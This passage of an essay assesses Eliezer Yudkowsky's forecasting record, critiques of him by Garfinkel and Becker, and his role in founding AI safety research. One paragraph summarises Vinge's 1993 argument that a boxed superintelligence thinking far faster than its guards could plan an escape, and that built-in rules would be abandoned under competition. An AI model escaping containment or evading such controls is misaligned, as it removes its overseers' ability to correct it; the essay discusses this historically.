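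In his autobiographical essays, Yudkowsky describes trusting superintelligence too much. Garfinkel instead accuses him of having been too alarmed about nanotechnology and too impressed by his own methods. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky had written 20,000 words about his errors, and asked what else he should confess. But Yudkowsky doesn't treat his fear of nanotechnology as an error in those essays. *Raised in Technophilia* presents it as the first sign that he was coming to his senses. Another commenter did find a later passage in which he mocks "a certain teenaged futurist" who had expected nanotechnological war before 2015.

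The table gives four of Garfinkel's examples. The third column shows whether each one comes from before or after late 2002, when Yudkowsky says he gave up his old belief.

| Date | What Yudkowsky expected | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010, followed by extinction unless superintelligence came first | Before |
| About 2001 | An AI from his own small team would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Before |
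| By 2005 | A few brilliant programmers could build a general AI from his newest theory | After |
| 2008 | A small team in a basement, with little computing power, would write an AI that rewrote itself and transformed the world | After |

Several people objected that the examples were old. One wrote that Garfinkel might as well have cited high-school essays, since Yudkowsky was barely twenty in 1999 and had disowned his early opinions. Garfinkel answered that high-school students don't usually found an organisation to deal with the danger they are writing about. The dates in the table also weaken the objection, because two of the four forecasts come from after the change of mind. By then Yudkowsky had become much more careful about what goals an AI would have, but he still expected that a handful of people could build one.

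The 2008 forecast comes from Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson, and people still disagree about who did better. Hanson stressed computing power and data, and modern AI has needed enormous amounts of both. But he also praised CYC, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end. The writer Gwern Branwen thinks Yudkowsky did better, because simple, general programs have taken over one field after another. Yudkowsky may have been right that general methods would win, while underestimating the computing power and data they would need.

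One commenter suggested that our survival might not count against the forecast of extinction, since nobody could be alive to see it come true. Another imagined being tied up with a friend called Eli, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with an even chance of exploding each minute. If nothing has happened after twelve hours, you should stop believing him. In any case, Yudkowsky had forecast both that nanotechnology would arrive and what people would do with it. The nanotechnology didn't arrive, and survivors could have seen it if it had.

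Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong lesson. In his view, anyone who does original work on a new subject will have a mixed record, and it is more useful to borrow such a person's ideas than his probabilities. He gave the example of an organisation that is valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Yudkowsky might put the chance of this at 90%, and Ngo at 10%. Suppose you halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and give the result 30% of the weight:

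(0.3 × 45%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 20.5%

Listening to Yudkowsky has about doubled the organisation's value, which Ngo considered a small difference given how uncertain everything else about such a grant is.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that some decisions depend far more on the exact figure. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, preventing the pandemic makes a lasting difference in half of those futures, so the work is worth 5,000 times as much. Yudkowsky's record as an early thinker is a good reason to look into a danger he points out. But a funder deciding whether to give up on preventing pandemics needs an accurate probability, and Garfinkel's examples count against relying on Yudkowsky's estimate.

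One commenter argued that if Yudkowsky tends to expect doom, he will spend more time than other people looking for ways the world might end, and is more likely to find one they have missed. The same trait could have made him both early to worry about AI and overconfident. Garfinkel similarly observed that a person can be early simply by believing something before the evidence supports it.

Garfinkel later admitted that he hadn't properly defended his main conclusion and had used the first examples that came to mind. In August 2023 a harsher critic wrote on the same forum that Yudkowsky was frequently, confidently and egregiously wrong. The examples came from the philosophy of consciousness, decision theory and the minds of animals. They may show that Yudkowsky is overconfident in general, but they are weak evidence about his forecasts.

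### The same story with a different ending

The science writer Adam Becker also criticises Yudkowsky in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the futures that Silicon Valley hopes for. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that Becker begins with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health, immortality and a life for everyone at least as good as having a mansion with robot servants. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker considers the dream of endless growth in space, with superintelligent AI to serve us, both implausible and morally fraught. On this view, Yudkowsky's hopes and fears belong to the same fantasy, and he changed only his prediction of how it would end.

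The table compares what he has believed at three dates.

| | 1999 | 2004 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | All intelligent life from Earth | The same | The same |
| Decisive event | The first superintelligence, unless nanotechnology comes first | The first superintelligence | The first superintelligence |
| Reason for urgency | Somebody will soon misuse nanotechnology | Faster computers will let less skilled people build a fatal AI | AI companies are getting close |
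| What to do | Build any superintelligence quickly | Work out how to make one friendly, then build it | Stop |
| Who should act | A few engineers | A few researchers | Governments |

The first two rows support Becker. The stakes and the decisive event have hardly changed in 25 years, and Yudkowsky has always thought that time is short, though his reason has changed twice. The last two rows show that much more than the ending has changed. In 1999 he wanted to leave the most important decisions to the people who wrote the AI's code, and he now wants governments to ban them from writing it.

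The table also separates two changes that people often treat as one. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the 2025 book, notes that Yudkowsky founded his institute to build a superintelligence rather than prevent one, and that this soon changed. But between 2000 and 2002 he only narrowed his goal, from building any superintelligence to building one he could prove friendly. Even in the interview with Horgan, some years after 2008, he said that if he ruled the world he would put researchers on an island to work on general AI in secret, with pay to match the best hedge funds. He came to favour stopping such work later still, and the autobiographical essays can't explain why.

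Asterisk also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares are persistently unable to update their beliefs. This seems odd as a general criticism of Yudkowsky, who has twice reversed his advice on the question he considers most important. It makes more sense as a complaint about the beliefs in the first two rows of the table.

Becker's criticism is most useful when we ask which of those beliefs Yudkowsky tested. In his crisis, he questioned what a superintelligence would *want*, but he went on assuming that it could do almost anything, although he later traced his overestimate of intelligence to the "happy death spiral" of his teens. He limited the assumption a little, and by 2002 the AI he imagined could no longer travel faster than light. But his change of mind is not independent evidence that the first superintelligence will have power over everyone. People who doubt that claim can accept everything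 he says about his old mistake and still not be worried.

The resemblance between Yudkowsky's hopes and his fears doesn't show that the claim is false. A doctor who first thinks a new drug will cure her patients, and then that it will poison them, believes throughout that the drug is powerful. We would test the drug rather than call her second opinion a fantasy because it resembles the first. Becker likewise needs reasons to think that AI can't become so powerful.

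### Earlier warnings

Many people worried about intelligent machines before Yudkowsky. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if people start a machine and can't interfere with it fast enough, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Wiener had already described the problem with the Outcome Pump, which does what its owner specified rather than what its owner meant.

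In his 1965 account of the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was willing to explain how they could control it. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer whose work gave Yudkowsky his vocation, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good hadn't followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

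Vinge called human extinction one possibility and considered two ways to prevent it. The first was to lock the machine up and let it communicate only through a narrow channel. But if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have about 19,000 years of thinking time each week to plan its escape. The second was to build rules into its mind. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than machines without them, so people competing with one another would choose the dangerous kind.

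Vinge also suggested, more hopefully, that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that fought to survive. Both the fear and the hope were in print three years before Yudkowsky took up the subject.

Others continued to warn about AI while Yudkowsky held the belief. Peter McCluskey did so in 1996, and Bostrom, Fabulich and den Otter did so between December 1998 and March 1999. Bill Joy published his warning in April 2000, five months before Yudkowsky announced that an AI should have a fallback morality. Yudkowsky was plainly not the first to raise the concern.

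Wiener and Good stated the problem first, but each went on to other things. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity, and put his effort into suggesting how people might enhance themselves with computers. Joy wanted scientists to abandon the research. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky assumed that somebody would build the machine, and tried to work out in detail how to give it good goals that it would keep as it improved itself. His solutions had serious faults, but he treated the danger as a technical problem on which people could make progress.

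### From a worry to a field of research

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Branwen claimed that Yudkowsky had created the field of AI safety and that everyone else's work in it derived from his. He gave the example of Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), which he described as Yudkowsky with an Oxford logo added. Another commenter replied with the December 1998 message in which Bostrom explains to Yudkowsky what later became the orthogonality thesis. A third pointed out that the book's chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion uses terms from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. The two men evidently borrowed from each other, but Bostrom was right before Yudkowsky about whether a superintelligence would automatically be good.

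Branwen's account of the research effort is better supported. He recalls that even on SL4, a mailing list whose members were more alarmed about AI than most, many people said there was no problem because any AI would automatically share human values. Yudkowsky's old belief was therefore common among the few people who took superintelligence seriously. When he gave it up, he had an organisation with money and staff devoted solely to superintelligence, which the others who were worried lacked.

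Yudkowsky's old belief led him to found that organisation to speed up the Singularity. Within a year, it had published *Creating Friendly AI*. His change of mind didn't create the Institute or the concern over AI, but it led the Institute to take up that concern. He might not have been in such a hurry to start an institute if he had seen the danger in 1997. Without his later change of mind, the first people with a full-time job preparing for superintelligence would have thought safety unnecessary.

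It is harder to judge how much difference this made later. One test case is Holden Karnofsky, who later directed millions of dollars to the field through the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to Branwen, Karnofsky saw no real problem when he first met the Institute's arguments in 2007. He later thought that people could avoid the danger by building AI as a tool rather than an agent. He also assumed that experts had good answers to Yudkowsky, but when he moved to San Francisco and asked them, he found that they had barely considered the question.

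Karnofsky wrote that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had a similar message to what Yudkowsky's institute had been saying "without much success", but was clearer and more careful. Branwen took this as proof that the funding can be traced back to Yudkowsky. His opponent in the thread took it as proof that Yudkowsky had put Karnofsky off and so deprived the field of about four years of support. Both could be right, since Yudkowsky may have kept the arguments in circulation while making them harder for outsiders to accept. Shah had heard several machine-learning researchers dismiss the subject as crazy stuff from Yudkowsky. He thought that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom would probably still have written his book, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell would probably still have given talks on the problem.

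The concern remained outside mainstream research for a long time. In the podcast episode *The Scouts*, the physicist Max Tegmark says he organised a meeting about AI in 2015 because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others were warning about AI from outside the field, while the researchers either weren't thinking about the problem or felt threatened. Yudkowsky probably mattered most between *Creating Friendly AI* and that meeting, when hardly anyone else was working on the problem full-time.

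Not everyone who learned from Yudkowsky that AI could become immensely powerful concluded, as he wanted, that they should leave it alone. Farrell mentions that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Shane Legg, who argued with him in the comments under the essays in 2008, co-founded DeepMind two years later.

### What one case can show

Yudkowsky is a counterexample to the claim that only people who are hostile to technology fear AI, and to the claim that nobody would abandon a plan after staking his career and reputation on it.

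A single case is much weaker evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose that 30% of enthusiasts who examine the argument for danger would accept it if it were sound, and 10% would accept it if it weren't. If you begin with no opinion either way, hearing about one convert raises the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to 75%. But you should also count the enthusiasts who examined the argument and weren't convinced. If there were five of them, the odds that it is sound are:

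3 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.85

The resulting probability is about 46%, slightly lower than the starting one. The numbers are invented, and real people don't make up their minds independently. Still, the SL4 members who kept expecting friendly machines didn't write twelve essays about it, as Yudkowsky did about changing his mind, so a reader who knows only his story will overestimate how persuasive the argument was.

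His story also isn't typical of how people come to worry about AI. Bostrom never held Yudkowsky's early belief, and Karnofsky began as a sceptic who thought there was nothing to discuss. Yudkowsky's temperament wouldn't explain why either of them became concerned.

One of Garfinkel's commenters proposed Soares as a second witness, because he joined the field much later than Yudkowsky, has thought about the problem for years, and estimates the danger at about the same level. Another answered that Soares ran MIRI, and that nobody who disagreed with Yudkowsky would have got the job. This is a fair reason not to count Soares as fully independent, but it doesn't explain how he came to agree with Yudkowsky.
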